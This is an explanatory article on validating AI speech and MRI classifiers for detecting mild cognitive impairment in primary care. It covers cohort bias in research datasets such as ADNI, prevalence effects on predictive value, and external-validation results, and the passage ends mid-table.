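# Validating AI screening tools for mild cognitive impairment before use in primary care

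## What does a cognitive-screening tool do in primary care?

Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable decline in memory or thinking, greater than expected for age, that leaves everyday independence largely intact. Family doctors do not always look for it, but when they do, they use short paper tests. Developers now propose software for this. A classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases) scores a patient's speech recording or brain scan. Patients who score above a chosen cut-off go on to further assessment, because the score alone is not a diagnosis. Validating the software means checking that it sorts reliably among the patients family doctors see, who may differ considerably from the people whose recordings or scans it learned from.

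### Mild cognitive impairment

Some cognitive decline is normal with age. People typically get slower at processing information, learning new things and remembering where they left an object, while vocabulary, general knowledge and practised skills remain stable, according to Alosa Health's *Managing cognitive impairment in older patients* (2026), a non-commercial guide for primary care. In MCI, the problems are large enough for other people to notice and for tests to detect, but the person still manages daily life, perhaps with more effort or a few workarounds.

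Cognitive impairment counts as dementia, rather than mild cognitive impairment (MCI), when a person loses independence in daily life. Practical Neurology's *Clinical Approach to Neurocognitive Symptoms* (2026) bases this distinction on function, which a doctor assesses by asking about managing money, taking medicines, driving, shopping and cooking. A brain scan doesn't contain this information and a speech recording includes it only by chance, so a tool that reads one or the other cannot directly tell MCI from dementia.

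The Alzheimer's Association (2025) distinguishes amnestic MCI, which mainly affects memory, from nonamnestic MCI, which affects abilities such as judgement or visual perception. It also describes the diagnosis as a doctor's best professional judgement about the reason for a person's symptoms. Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause, but according to Practical Neurology, sedatives, sleep apnoea, heavy drinking and hearing loss can all mimic cognitive decline or make it worse. It is uncertain how much such factors contribute to any given patient's symptoms.

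Estimates of how common MCI is depend heavily on the criteria. Alosa Health puts the figure at 15% to 22% of Americans aged 65 and over. The US Preventive Services Task Force's 2020 statement, *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults*, cites published estimates from 3% to 42%.

Many people with MCI never develop dementia, and a good number return to normal cognition. The best recent figures come from Hisayama, Japan, where over 92% of residents aged 65 and over take part in repeated surveys. Takabatake, Ohara and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term and long-term reversion rates to normal cognition and their contributing factors*, followed 380 cases of MCI there. After five years, 31.3% had normal cognition, 26.8% still had MCI, 27.9% had dementia and 14.0% had died. Among those under 75, about half returned to normal. Recovery often did not last. Of those who had returned to normal by the 2017–2018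 survey, 48.1% were still normal five years later and 32.7% had MCI again.

Some of this movement is real recovery and some is noise. *Longitudinal Patterns and Predictors of Cognitive Impairment Classification Stability* lists fatigue on the day, practice at the test and measurement error among the possible reasons. It gives return rates of roughly 25–30% in community studies and 8–14% in clinic studies, where patients tend to be more impaired to begin with. This complicates validation because the label "impaired", which determines whether a tool's result counts as correct, can change without any change in the brain. The label also seems to be less stable in the community than in the memory clinic.

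### How doctors find it now

Assessment usually starts because the patient, a relative or the doctor is worried. The doctor may then give a brief paper test. The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) has 12 tasks covering memory, attention, language, orientation, planning and copying shapes, and is scored from 0 to 30. The older Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) also has a maximum score of 30. The Mini-Cog takes about three minutes and asks the patient to recall three words and draw a clock. A low score on the MoCA or MMSE suggests impairment, whereas on AI tools a high score generally does.

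Cognitive-screening tests detect dementia better than MCI. The MMSE flagged 89% of people with dementia in the 14 studies that the USPSTF pooled. According to Practical Neurology, it flagged only 18% to 45% of people with MCI in the original MoCA validation study, while the MoCA flagged roughly 80% to 90%. Doctors can reduce the MoCA's false alarms, particularly among people with less schooling, by lowering its cut-off from 26 to 24.

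After a poor result, Practical Neurology recommends blood tests, an MRI scan and, where Alzheimer's disease looks likely, a blood test for the proteins involved in it. Specialists can add hours of neuropsychological testing, spinal fluid analysis or a scan that shows amyloid, one of those proteins. Any of these later assessments, or the paper test itself, can serve as the reference standard, which researchers treat as the truth when they test a tool.

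Most MCI in US primary care goes undiagnosed. In *Detection Rates of Mild Cognitive Impairment in Primary Care*, Liu, Jun and colleagues (2023) compared the number of diagnoses recorded for the patients of 226,756 primary-care clinicians with the number expected. They estimated the expected number from a national survey that includes cognitive testing, using patients' age, sex, ethnicity and eligibility for Medicaid, the insurance programme for people on low incomes. About 19% of a typical clinician's older patients were expected to have MCI, but only about 1% had a diagnosis. On average, clinicians and their referral partners had detected 8% of expected cases, and even specialists in geriatric medicine had detected only 19%.

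The team acknowledge that their demographic model is crude, and one of them works for the drug company Genentech. But Couch, Ugoh and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *MCI is underdiagnosed among Medicare beneficiaries in the United States*. They searched the billing records of people whose own survey results fitted MCI and found a diagnosis for 10.6%. Both studies would count a patient as missed if the doctor told them the diagnosis but didn't record it. Both also define MCI by test scores, so some of the people counted as missed would have tested normal a few years later anyway. The gap is still far too large for either problem to explain.

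*Adaptive pathways for multimodal community-based detection of cognitive impairment* lists short consultations, poor reimbursement, stigma, uncertainty about subtle cases and limited access to specialists as barriers to detecting cognitive impairment in primary care. In the US, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pays for an annual wellness visit that must include a cognitive assessment, though the rules don't specify a test. According to *Enhancing Dementia Care in Primary Care*, only 23% to 34% of eligible people have the visit, and fewer than 30% of visits include the assessment. Multiplying these figures suggests that at most about one in ten eligible people is checked this way.

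Earlier detection would let doctors deal with treatable causes and would give patients time to plan. A newer reason for it is the arrival of the drugs lecanemab and donanemab. They clear amyloid from the brain and slow Alzheimer's disease but don't reverse it, so doctors want to find candidates at the stage of MCI or mild dementia.

### Screening, assessment and the Task Force

Screening means testing people who have no recognised signs or symptoms. Assessing someone after they or a relative report a problem is different, even when the doctor uses the same test, because impairment is more common in that group and the patient has already asked for an answer. The distinction is not sharp, since half to three-quarters of adults have at least minor concerns about their memory. But software that runs at every visit by an older patient is clearly screening.

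In the United States the body that judges screening is the Task Force, a panel independent of the government in its recommendations. Its grades carry money: a service with an A or B grade is one that most insurers must cover free of charge, as AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) explains. In February 2020 the panel gave cognitive screening neither. It issued an "I statement", a finding that the evidence is insufficient to weigh benefits against harms, and it stressed that this is a recommendation neither for nor against. (Liu and colleagues suspect that some doctors read it as "against".)

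The panel found only one trial of screening itself. The trial had 4,005 participants and showed no difference in quality of life, use of health care or advance planning, and no rise in depression or anxiety. But 66% of the people who screened positive refused the diagnostic follow-up, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of screening when people do get follow-up. A more accurate test would not have solved the problem of refusal. Four trials of older drugs in people with MCI found no improvement in cognition.

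The USPSTF is updating its 2020 position on cognitive screening. The review plan, *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2025), adds lecanemab and donanemab to the treatments under review. For accuracy, it includes the MoCA, the MMSE, and tests that take under five minutes and appear in at least two studies. It excludes imaging and blood biomarkers as screening tests, studies that recruit from memory clinics, and case-control studies, which compare people known to be ill with people known to be well. MRI classifiers are therefore excluded, and the rules on study design would probably exclude most published research on speech classifiers. The Task Force met in November 2026, its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025, and considered drafts on cervical cancer, alcohol and perinatal depression. It has issued no new recommendation on cognitive screening, so the 2020 position stands.

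### From a recording to a flag

The clearest example of a speech tool in a real clinic comes from Colonel, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic Analysis of Primary Care Patient-provider Conversations to Screen for Cognitive Impairment*, who recorded 787 English-speaking patients aged 55 and over during routine visits in New York. None had a diagnosis of MCI or dementia on file. The version they judged best for screening works like this:

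1. A microphone on the patient's lapel or collar records the visit, which lasted about 30 minutes on average.
2. Software silences the stretches in which nobody speaks and cuts the recording into 30-second segments.
3. Each segment passes through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. The researchers ignore the words it could transcribe and keep the numbers from its last internal layer, which describe the sound.
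4. A classifier turns those numbers into a probability that the segment comes from an impaired patient.
5. The program combines the segment probabilities into one score between 0 and 1.
6. If the score exceeds the cut-off, 0.39 in this version, the program flags the patient for a formal cognitive test.

The classifier was trained on patients who had also taken the MoCA, and "impaired" meant a MoCA score at least one standard deviation below the norm for the patient's age and education. The tool therefore predicts a low MoCA score, not a specialist's diagnosis of MCI. Reading its output as a probability requires a separate check of its calibration, which tests whether about 30 in 100 people with an output of 0.3 are impaired.

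Other tools differ mainly at the third step. Some measure acoustic features that a person could name, such as speech rate, the length of pauses and small irregularities in pitch and loudness. Others work from a transcript. In *Speech-derived digital biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment*, Wang and Zhong describe the usual signs in transcripts as a narrower vocabulary, more vague words like "thing", shorter sentences and weaker connections between sentences. Transcript tools also need automatic transcription, and any errors in it affect the score.

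Most of this research does not use doctor's visits. *A Systematic Review of Natural Language Processing Techniques for Early Detection* (Shankar, Bundele and Mukhopadhyay, 2025) covers 51 studies, in which the most common task was describing a picture, often a kitchen scene known as the Cookie Theft. Tools that combined sound and words did best on average, but those averages mix dementia with MCI, and dementia is easier to detect. Wang and Zhong add that most studies in the field rely on internal validation, which tests the tool on held-back recordings from the same collection used to train it.

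### From a scan to a flag

An MRI tool can work in either of two ways. The older way starts by measuring the brain. Software sorts each small cube of the image into grey matter, white matter or fluid, lines the image up with a standard template and adds up the volumes. It then divides by the volume inside the skull, because people with bigger heads have bigger brains. Takabatake and colleagues did this in Hisayama, with a template for East Asian brains, and found that brain tissue filled about 66% of the space inside the skull in people with MCI. A classifier can combine such figures into a score, often with the volume of the hippocampus (a structure essential to memory that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease). As with speech, the tool flags the patient if the score crosses a cut-off.

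In the Hisayama study, people with MCI whose brains filled more of the skull were more likely to return to normal, even after the team adjusted for age and sex. However, this difference between group averages does not show that brain volume can reliably predict which individuals will improve.

The newer route feeds the image directly into a neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable numerical weights, without measuring anything first. Training adjusts the weights until the output matches the labels. The network can use patterns that nobody thought to measure, but a doctor has no list of volumes to check, and it is hard to tell whether a high score reflects shrinkage or some quirk of the scanner. Both routes need many labelled scans, and many developers take them from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a North American research cohort.

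The two kinds of tool are also used at different points in a patient's care. A speech tool could run during an ordinary visit, before anyone suspects a problem. An MRI tool needs a scan, and in Practical Neurology's pathway a doctor refers the patient for one after an abnormal bedside test and blood work. By then the doctor has already decided that the patient needs a closer look and is trying to find out what is wrong.

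### How to count the errors

Colonel and colleagues also tested the New York speech tool on 179 patients in Chicago, where it flagged 68.2% of impaired patients and left 63.6% of unimpaired patients unflagged. Suppose the tool screens 100 patients, 20 of them impaired. At those rates, rounded to whole people, the patients divide as follows.

| | Impaired | Unimpaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 29 | 43 |
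| Not flagged | 6 | 51 | 57 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The standard measures are all fractions of this table:

- Prevalence is the share of the tested population that is impaired: 20 of 100, or 20%.
- Sensitivity is the share of impaired people whom the tool flags: 14 of 20, or 70%. The other 6 give a false-negative rate of 30%.
- Specificity is the share of unimpaired people whom the tool leaves unflagged: 51 of 80, or 64%.
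- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are impaired: 14 of 43, or 33%. (The researchers' own figure for Chicago was 30.4%.)
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged people who are unimpaired: 51 of 57, or 89%.

Among these patients, 20% of whom were impaired, a negative result from the voice-based tool raises the chance that a patient is unimpaired from 80% to 89% (the NPV), and a positive result raises the chance of impairment from 20% to 33% (the PPV). That may be enough to decide who should take a ten-minute paper test, but it is far from enough to tell someone they have MCI. PPV also falls as prevalence falls. If 10% of patients were impaired instead of 20%, this tool's PPV would drop to 16%, according to Psychiatric News' *Assessing Cognitive Status With Acoustics* (2026), which covered the study when it appeared in *JAMA Neurology* in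 June 2026.

Research papers most often quote the AUC (area under the curve), which is not in the table. It is the chance that a randomly chosen impaired person scores higher than a randomly chosen unimpaired one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best AUC in Chicago was 0.727, which Psychiatric News mistakenly reported as an overall accuracy of around 73%. Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the tool sorts correctly. In the table it is 65%, and a tool that flagged nobody would be 80% accurate.

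The AUC describes how well the scores rank patients across every possible cut-off, but a clinic has to choose a single cut-off. The best AUC was about 0.73 in both New York and Chicago, yet the screening version flagged 83.4% of impaired patients in New York and 68.2% in Chicago.

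## How do research volunteers differ from primary-care patients?

Few developers record patients during ordinary appointments, although Colonel's team did so in New York. Most train their tools on scans or recordings that a research project has collected from volunteers. These volunteers tend to have more schooling and fewer other illnesses than a family doctor's patients. The project also decides in advance roughly how many of them will be impaired.

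### Who takes part in ADNI

ADNI began in 2003 and recruits people aged 55 to 90 at about 60 sites in the United States and Canada. It aims to find out whether scans, other biological markers and cognitive tests can track the progression of MCI and early Alzheimer's disease. Gianattasio, Bennett and colleagues (2021) explain in *Generalizability of findings from a clinical sample to a community-based sample* that ADNI's organisers wanted a sample like a drug trial's. Earlier phases therefore accepted people in good general health and excluded those with marked depressive symptoms or signs that blood-vessel disease was causing their cognitive problems.

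The current phase, ADNI4, has looser rules, which Rivera Mindt, Arentoft and colleagues (2024) set out in *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative-4 (ADNI-4) Engagement Core*. To enter as someone with MCI, a person must meet all of these conditions:

- The person, a study partner or a clinician reports a concern about the person's memory.
- The person recalls little of a short story after a delay. Out of 25 points, the most they may score is 11 with 16 or more years of education, 9 with 8 to 15 years, and 6 with 7 years or fewer.
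- Their MMSE score is between 24 and 30, with possible exceptions for people with under 8 years of education.
- Their Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) is 0.5. A clinician gives this rating after interviewing the person and someone who knows them well; 0 is normal and 1 is mild dementia.
- The site's physician judges that they function too well for a diagnosis of dementia.

These rules select for amnestic MCI. People whose judgement has declined but whose memory is intact do not qualify, although a family doctor would want a screening tool to find them too.

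Participants must also agree to MRI and PET scans, blood and genetic tests, and repeat visits, and must name a study partner who is in touch with them for at least two hours a week. ADNI4 still excludes anyone who has had a major depressive episode in the past year or whose MRI shows a large stroke. This is reasonable in a study of Alzheimer's disease. But a depressed widower with no study partner may well ask his family doctor about his memory, and the ADNI data used to train classifiers include few people like him.

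*Alzheimer's clinical research data via R packages* (Donohue, Hussen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes all 3,032 people who had enrolled. Participants had an average of 16.0 years of education, roughly equivalent to a four-year college degree. About 81% were White, 13% were Black, and 44% had MCI when they joined.

Between ADNI's first phase and ADNI4, the White share of participants fell from 93% to 50%, while the Black share rose from 4.8% to 35% and the Hispanic share from 2.3% to 13%. Average schooling hardly changed, rising from 15.5 years to 15.8.

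ADNI4's recruitment target helps to explain this. The study wants at least half of its new participants to come from underrepresented groups, and a person counts if they belong to an ethnic minority, have 12 or fewer years of education, or live in a rural area. Recruiters can therefore meet the target with graduates who belong to an ethnic minority or live in a rural area. To broaden recruitment, they dropped the compulsory lumbar puncture, asked less of study partners and worked with community organisations. By April 2024, 60% of new clinic participants came from groups underrepresented by ethnicity or education. In *The ADNI4 Digital Study*, which used online advertising aimed at Black and Latino older adults, 45% of participants belonged to ethnic minorities, but only 4% had 12 or fewer years of education. ADNI now has a sub-study for up to 200 people who either attend community or rural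 health centres or have 12 or fewer years of education. These changes do not affect the classifiers that developers have already trained on ADNI's earlier phases.

### ADNI beside a community sample

Gianattasio's team compared 1,787 participants from ADNI with 6,445 from the Atherosclerosis Risk in Communities study (ARIC). All were Black or White and aged 65 or over. ARIC recruited adults in four US communities in the late 1980s, largely by random sampling from sources such as jury lists and driving records.

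| | ADNI | ARIC |
|---|---|---|
| Education beyond high school | 84.8% | 51.6% |
| Black | 4.0% | 23.7% |
| History of high blood pressure | 48.2% | 76.6% |
| Carries APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease | 45.0% | 29.1% |
| MCI | 42.6% | 21.3% |
| Dementia | 17.5% | 5.3% |
| MMSE score below 25 | 14.8% | 14.9% |

The last row is surprising because the same share of both groups scored below 25 on the MMSE, even though MCI or dementia was more than twice as common among ADNI participants (60% against 27%). Schooling probably accounts for some of this, because people with more education tend to score higher and can decline considerably before they fall below 25.

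ARIC is not a sample of primary-care patients either. One site recruited only Black residents, so the study's racial mix is partly due to its design. Of the 15,792 people who joined, 5,765 had died by the visit that supplied these figures and 3,489 were unable or unwilling to attend. The frailest people are therefore probably missing from ARIC too, and the difference in health between ADNI participants and primary-care patients may be larger than the table shows.

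A different mix of people would matter less if the same relationships held in both cohorts. Gianattasio and colleagues estimated the same associations in each, such as the one between age and brain volume, and found that about 34% differed significantly, compared with about 5% expected by chance. When they kept only White participants without dementia, 30% still differed, so matching on race and diagnosis does not remove the discrepancy.

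The regions of the cortex that typically shrink in Alzheimer's disease differ more with age in ARIC than in ADNI, which matters for MRI classifiers. People ten years older had 0.72 standard deviations less volume in these regions in ARIC, but only 0.42 less in ADNI. A classifier that learned the normal amount of shrinkage at 85 from ADNI would tend to misclassify ordinary ageing in ARIC as illness.

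The schooling gap is even wider between ADNI and AddNeuroMed, a European cohort. *Differences in cohort study data affect external validation of artificial intelligence models* reports that people with MCI had an average of 15.9 years of education in ADNI and 10.0 in AddNeuroMed.

### NACC, AIBL and OASIS

The National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC) pools data from research centres across the United States. *NACC data* (Chan, Xia and Kukull, 2025) describes 51,984 people who joined at 42 centres between 2005 and 2024. Each centre recruits for its own purposes. Across centres, the share of participants with no more than a high-school education ranges from 6% to 42%, and the share with normal cognition from 18% to 76%. Overall, 58% of participants had a parent, sibling or child with cognitive impairment, which is a common reason to volunteer for this kind of research.

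Chan and colleagues argue that a sample need not be representative to be useful. They reason that a biological cause of disease should have an effect in any group, and that a varied sample may reveal more than a representative one. This is a fair defence of using NACC to study causes, but it helps a developer less, because a screening tool's PPV depends on who takes the test and the ARIC comparison gives reason to doubt that the associations hold in other groups. NACC's variety is still useful to a developer, who can train a tool on some centres and test it on others that recruit very differently.

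Researchers often use the Australian Imaging, Biomarkers and Lifestyle study (AIBL) and the Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS) to test classifiers trained on ADNI, as Samper-González, Burgos and colleagues (2018) did in *Reproducible evaluation of classification methods in Alzheimer's disease*. AIBL had enrolled 211 people with Alzheimer's disease, 133 with MCI and 768 healthy controls, about half of whom reported memory complaints. AIBL's MRI scans use the same scanning sequence as ADNI's, so a classifier's success on AIBL reveals little about how well it will work with a different sequence.

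The OASIS set in that study contains 416 people aged 18 to 96. A hundred of those over 60 have been diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease, but no one in the set has been diagnosed with MCI, so it cannot be used to validate a tool for detecting MCI.

### The speech collections

Speech researchers have much less data. The table shows four of the collections they use. The sizes of the first three come from *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026). DementiaBank, an online archive, holds the Pitt corpus, from which the organisers of the ADReSS challenge drew their balanced subset.

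| Collection | Size | Tasks | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt corpus | 282 speakers | Picture description (Cookie Theft), word fluency, making sentences | 181 Alzheimer's disease, 101 healthy |
| ADReSS | 156 speakers | Picture description (Cookie Theft) | 78 Alzheimer's disease, 78 healthy |
| TAUKADIAL | 507 recordings | Picture description, in English or Chinese | MCI or healthy |
| PROCESS | Fewer than 200 speakers | Picture description and word fluency, in English | Healthy, MCI or dementia |

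A high score on ADReSS, or on the Pitt groups in the table, shows that a tool can tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, but not that it can detect MCI. TAUKADIAL and PROCESS are closer to what a family doctor needs because their labels include MCI.

The test sets are also small. ADReSS has 108 speakers for training and 48 for testing, and half of each group have Alzheimer's disease, so sensitivity is measured on only 24 people. If a tool flags 20 of them, its sensitivity is 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 93%. This sample is too small to distinguish two tools whose results differ by a couple of speakers, even though a leaderboard will rank one above the other.

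### How far the field depends on ADNI

*Machine learning of neuroimaging to diagnose cognitive impairment and dementia* (Pellegrini, Ballerini and colleagues, 2018) reviewed studies published between 2006 and 2016. Of the 144 comparisons analysed, 120 used ADNI data and only seven used data from researchers' own local sources.

In November 2026, Huang and colleagues still describe heavy reliance on a few collections, with ADNI dominant for brain scans and the Pitt and ADReSS recordings for speech. A single reviewer selected the studies, and the review gives no new count to compare with the 120 of 144, so it cannot show whether this reliance has eased. They also note that many researchers still test tools by randomly splitting one cohort into training and test sets. Both sets then contain people recruited in the same way and under the same entry rules, so the result does not show how well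 the tool works for patients who would not have entered the cohort.

### Four kinds of cohort shift

Cohort shift is any difference between the people, measurements or labels a tool was built on and those in the setting where it is used. In the formal version given by Huang's team, the distribution of the tool's measurements can change, the proportions of the true labels can change, or the relationship between the two can change, so that the same scan or voice recording implies a different chance of impairment. A clinic needs to know the cause of such a change. The main possible causes are different people, different measurement, different prevalence and a different meaning of the label.

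Differences between study populations are hard to adjust for. *Are the factors associated with cognitive performance generalizable across cohorts?* (Liu, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) compared 405 ADNI participants with 775 from U.S. POINTER, a lifestyle trial that recruited older adults from the community. The researchers matched the groups on age, sex, CDR score and APOE ε4, but 44.4% of the POINTER group had a history of smoking, against 8.3% in ADNI. The cohorts also differed in how tau, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease, related to cognition. Among people with amyloid in the brain, more tau in one memory-related region was associated with lower scores for overall cognition, verbal memory and planning in ADNI, but only for verbal memory in POINTER. The researchers expected blood-vessel disease or brain shrinkage to explain this discrepancy, but neither did, so a developer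 would not know what to correct for.

Measurements can differ between research and routine care even when the people are the same. For each person in OASIS, researchers took three or four scans in one session and averaged them, which gives a cleaner image than the single scan a hospital would normally take. Similarly, the task, room and microphone all change when a speech tool moves from picture descriptions recorded in a research assessment to a consultation about blood pressure recorded by a microphone on the patient's collar.

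Prevalence differs because researchers choose what share of their volunteers are impaired. Half of the ADReSS speakers are impaired, whereas about 19% of a typical US clinician's older patients would be expected to have MCI. A tool with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% has a PPV of 80% when half the people tested are impaired. At 19% prevalence its PPV is 48%, so slightly more than half of the people it flags are unimpaired. PPV falls even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so a developer can report those two figures honestly and still give doctors the wrong impression.

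The meaning of the MCI label can also differ between studies. In the POINTER comparison, about the same share of each group had a CDR of 0.5 (22.1% in POINTER and 20.7% in ADNI), and the POINTER group did worse on the cognitive tests. Yet only 5.9% of the POINTER group had a diagnosis of MCI, compared with 23.2% of the ADNI group, so the label evidently covered different people in the two studies. OASIS labels everyone with a CDR above 0 as having Alzheimer's disease. Of its 100 patients, 70 have a CDR of 0.5, the rating that ADNI requires for MCI, so a person with the same symptoms could be an MCI case in ADNI and an Alzheimer's case in OASIS.

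These shifts usually occur together, so when a tool performs worse in a new clinic, researchers cannot tell from the overall result which shift is responsible.

### The spectrum effect

A test looks more accurate when researchers try it only on clear cases of a disease and very healthy controls, because this leaves out the people who are hard to classify. Epidemiologists call this the spectrum effect.

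A simple model illustrates how much the AUC of the same tool can vary with the people tested. Suppose the tool's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in each group, and the two averages lie d standard deviations apart. Then AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If people with established Alzheimer's disease score 2 standard deviations above very healthy controls, the AUC is 0.92. If they are replaced with people who have MCI and score only 1 standard deviation above the controls, the AUC drops to 0.76. If the controls are also replaced with ordinary patients, whose poor sleep or low mood raises their average by 0.3 standard deviations, it drops to 0.69.

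Published results follow the same pattern. In the review by Pellegrini and colleagues, most MRI classifiers correctly classified 80% to 100% of people when distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from good health. The range was 60% to 90% for distinguishing MCI from good health. Accuracy also dropped within studies that made both comparisons on the same data, so weaker methods are unlikely to be the only explanation. Researchers had tested the easier Alzheimer's comparison more than twice as often as the MCI comparison.

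Some speech studies have compared groups that were already very easy to tell apart. According to Shankar and colleagues, Horigome and colleagues detected dementia from free conversation with an AUC of 0.935. The average MMSE score was 16.4 in their dementia group and 28.6 in the comparison group, with so little overlap that the MMSE alone would have separated almost everyone. Hajjar and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.80 for the harder task of distinguishing MCI from normal cognition.

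How a study selects its controls matters as much as how it selects its cases. In its first three phases, ADNI accepted people as cognitively normal only if they had no memory complaints, though most adults have at least minor ones. A classifier trained on those phases has therefore learned to distinguish people with MCI from an unrepresentative minority of cognitively normal adults. ADNI4 admits controls with or without memory concerns, so accuracy measured on its data should be more realistic and will very likely be lower.

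### When reference standards disagree

Many of the studies that Shankar's team reviewed used a clinical diagnosis as the reference standard, while others used the MMSE, a version of the MoCA or the CDR.

Researchers who label people using a paper test need a cut-off, which they often set relative to the norm, the average score of healthy people of similar age and education. In a normal distribution, about 16% of people score more than one standard deviation below the average, so a cut-off there would mark about 16% of a population as impaired even if nobody were ill. Moving the cut-off to 1.5 standard deviations reduces this to about 7% but misses more people with real but slight impairment. The New York speech study used a cut-off of one standard deviation on the MoCA, so its impaired group will have included some healthy people with low scores.

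A specialist instead looks for decline from the person's own earlier level. A retired judge who has lost a good deal of her memory may still score around the average for her age and education, so the test classes her as normal, while a specialist who has talked to her husband may diagnose MCI. A man who has always been poor at tests may score low enough to suggest MCI without having declined. A low MoCA score can also indicate dementia, which a specialist would rule out before diagnosing MCI.

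Validating a tool against a paper test can make it look much less sensitive than it is. Suppose a specialist would diagnose MCI in 20 of 100 patients, and a paper test with a cut-off at one standard deviation picks up 16 of them. The paper test will also flag about 13 of the 80 healthy patients, so it labels 29 people as impaired. A perfect tool, which flags exactly the 20 people the specialist would diagnose, would find only 16 of those 29, a measured sensitivity of 55%.

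A developer who trains a tool on labels from a paper test teaches it to reproduce the test's errors, including any that mainly affect one group of patients. If the validation study uses the same test to score the tool, it will count those errors as correct answers.

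## How well do brain-scan classifiers work outside research cohorts?

Researchers test whether a classifier works outside its training cohort by running it, without retraining, on scans from elsewhere. Its accuracy depends mostly on who is in the new sample and which groups it has to tell apart. Classifiers detect established Alzheimer's disease in another country's memory clinics almost as well as in their training cohort. They can do much worse on scans from ordinary hospitals, and they barely distinguish MCI from normal ageing among older people in the general population.

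### Alzheimer's disease in memory clinics

Memory clinics see patients whom another doctor has usually referred. Bron, Klein and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-cohort generalizability of deep and conventional machine learning for MRI-based diagnosis*, tested classifiers on such patients at a time when they could cite only four earlier studies with an external data set. They trained on ADNI scans of 336 people with Alzheimer's disease and 520 controls, then tested on patients from the eight Dutch university medical centres. One classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the flat boundary that best separates two groups of data points. The other was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which builds its own features from the image. Both did best with maps of grey matter corrected for head size, which gave these AUCs:

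| Task | Classifier | Within ADNI | Dutch memory clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease or not | SVM | 0.940 | 0.896 |
| Alzheimer's disease or not | CNN | 0.933 | 0.876 |
| Will MCI progress to dementia? | SVM | 0.756 | 0.665 |
| Will MCI progress to dementia? | CNN | 0.742 | 0.702 |

The Dutch figures for diagnosis may slightly overstate accuracy. The patients with Alzheimer's disease had an average age of 73, while the comparison group, who had memory complaints but no diagnosis of MCI or dementia, averaged 63. In ADNI, both groups averaged between 74 and 75. Brains shrink with age, so a classifier can get some of the Dutch cases right by distinguishing older brains from younger ones.

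De Vos, Schouten and colleagues (2020) corrected for age in *Pre-trained MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification models to classify memory clinic patients*. They trained on 76 patients and 173 healthy people from Graz, Austria, used the healthy group to estimate the normal effect of age on every measurement, and subtracted that effect before scoring 189 patients at four Dutch memory clinics. Even with this correction, the AUC for distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from memory complaints was 0.85, down from 0.94 in Graz. Some of the drop is probably due to the spectrum effect, because the Dutch patients with Alzheimer's disease were less impaired (an average MMSE score of 24.0, against 20.4 in Graz).

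Anatomical measurements transferred best. A classifier that used only grey-matter density fell from an AUC of 0.91 in Graz to 0.86 in the Dutch clinics. One that used only slow fluctuations in brain activity, measured with functional MRI, fell from 0.81 to 0.55, which is close to guessing. The Graz results alone would have given a developer good reason to include those fluctuations.

A classifier's AUC can also stay about the same across datasets while the share of cases it misses changes. In *Generalizable, Reproducible, and Neuroscientifically Interpretable Imaging Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease*, researchers trained a classifier on ADNI and tested it on their own multi-centre database, then did the reverse. The AUC was about 0.91 both times, but the classifier missed about one in eight people with Alzheimer's disease when tested on ADNI and about one in five when tested on the other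 database.

### Predicting who will get worse

The lower half of Bron's table covers people already diagnosed with MCI. The team scored them using the classifier that separates Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing, rather than training a new one, and compared the scores with what later happened to the patients. The team assumed that an MCI brain that looks more like Alzheimer's is more likely to deteriorate.

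Only 48 of the 139 Dutch patients with MCI progressed to dementia, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the SVM's AUC runs from 0.576 to 0.760, so its true AUC could be anywhere from slightly better than chance to as good as in ADNI. The prediction task also differed between cohorts. ADNI admitted only people with amnestic MCI, and the researchers counted progression within three years. The Dutch clinics used a broader definition of MCI, and follow-up varied from one to five years.

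*Applying Automated MR-Based Diagnostic Methods to the Memory Clinic* reports a smaller test that compared the software with doctors. The tool predicted progression with an AUC of 0.80 in its training set and 0.73 among 28 local patients with MCI, while the clinicians reached 0.81. With so few patients, the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the scan tool provided information the doctors didn't already have.

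Researchers have more recently tried "brain age", the age that software estimates from a scan. HospiMedica's *AI-Derived Brain Age from MRI Predicts Future Dementia Risk* covers an August 2026 study in *Neurology*. Among people with memory complaints but no impairment, each extra year of brain age was associated with a 9% higher relative risk of progression. Among people with MCI, brain age added little to visual ratings of the scans.

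Such predictions could help a specialist decide which patients to follow closely. A family doctor usually needs to find out first whether the patient has MCI.

### Detecting MCI itself

De Vos's team also tested how well their anatomical classifier could distinguish MCI from memory complaints in the Dutch clinics, where it had an AUC of 0.69. With a cut-off of 0.5, it flagged 51% of the patients with MCI and 19% of the others.

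Bouts, van der Grond and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of mild cognitive impairment in a community‐dwelling population*, trained on almost the same people from Graz but tested on participants in the Rotterdam Study, which invites residents of one city district whether or not they have any complaint. Of the 665 people analysed, all over 60, 48 had MCI and 617 did not. The researchers built one model from all the Graz patients with Alzheimer's disease, one from the milder cases and one from the more advanced cases. They trained a fourth on the Rotterdam participants themselves and tested it by cross-validation, repeatedly training on nine tenths of the people and testing on the rest.

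| Trained on | AUC in Graz | AUC for MCI in Rotterdam | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
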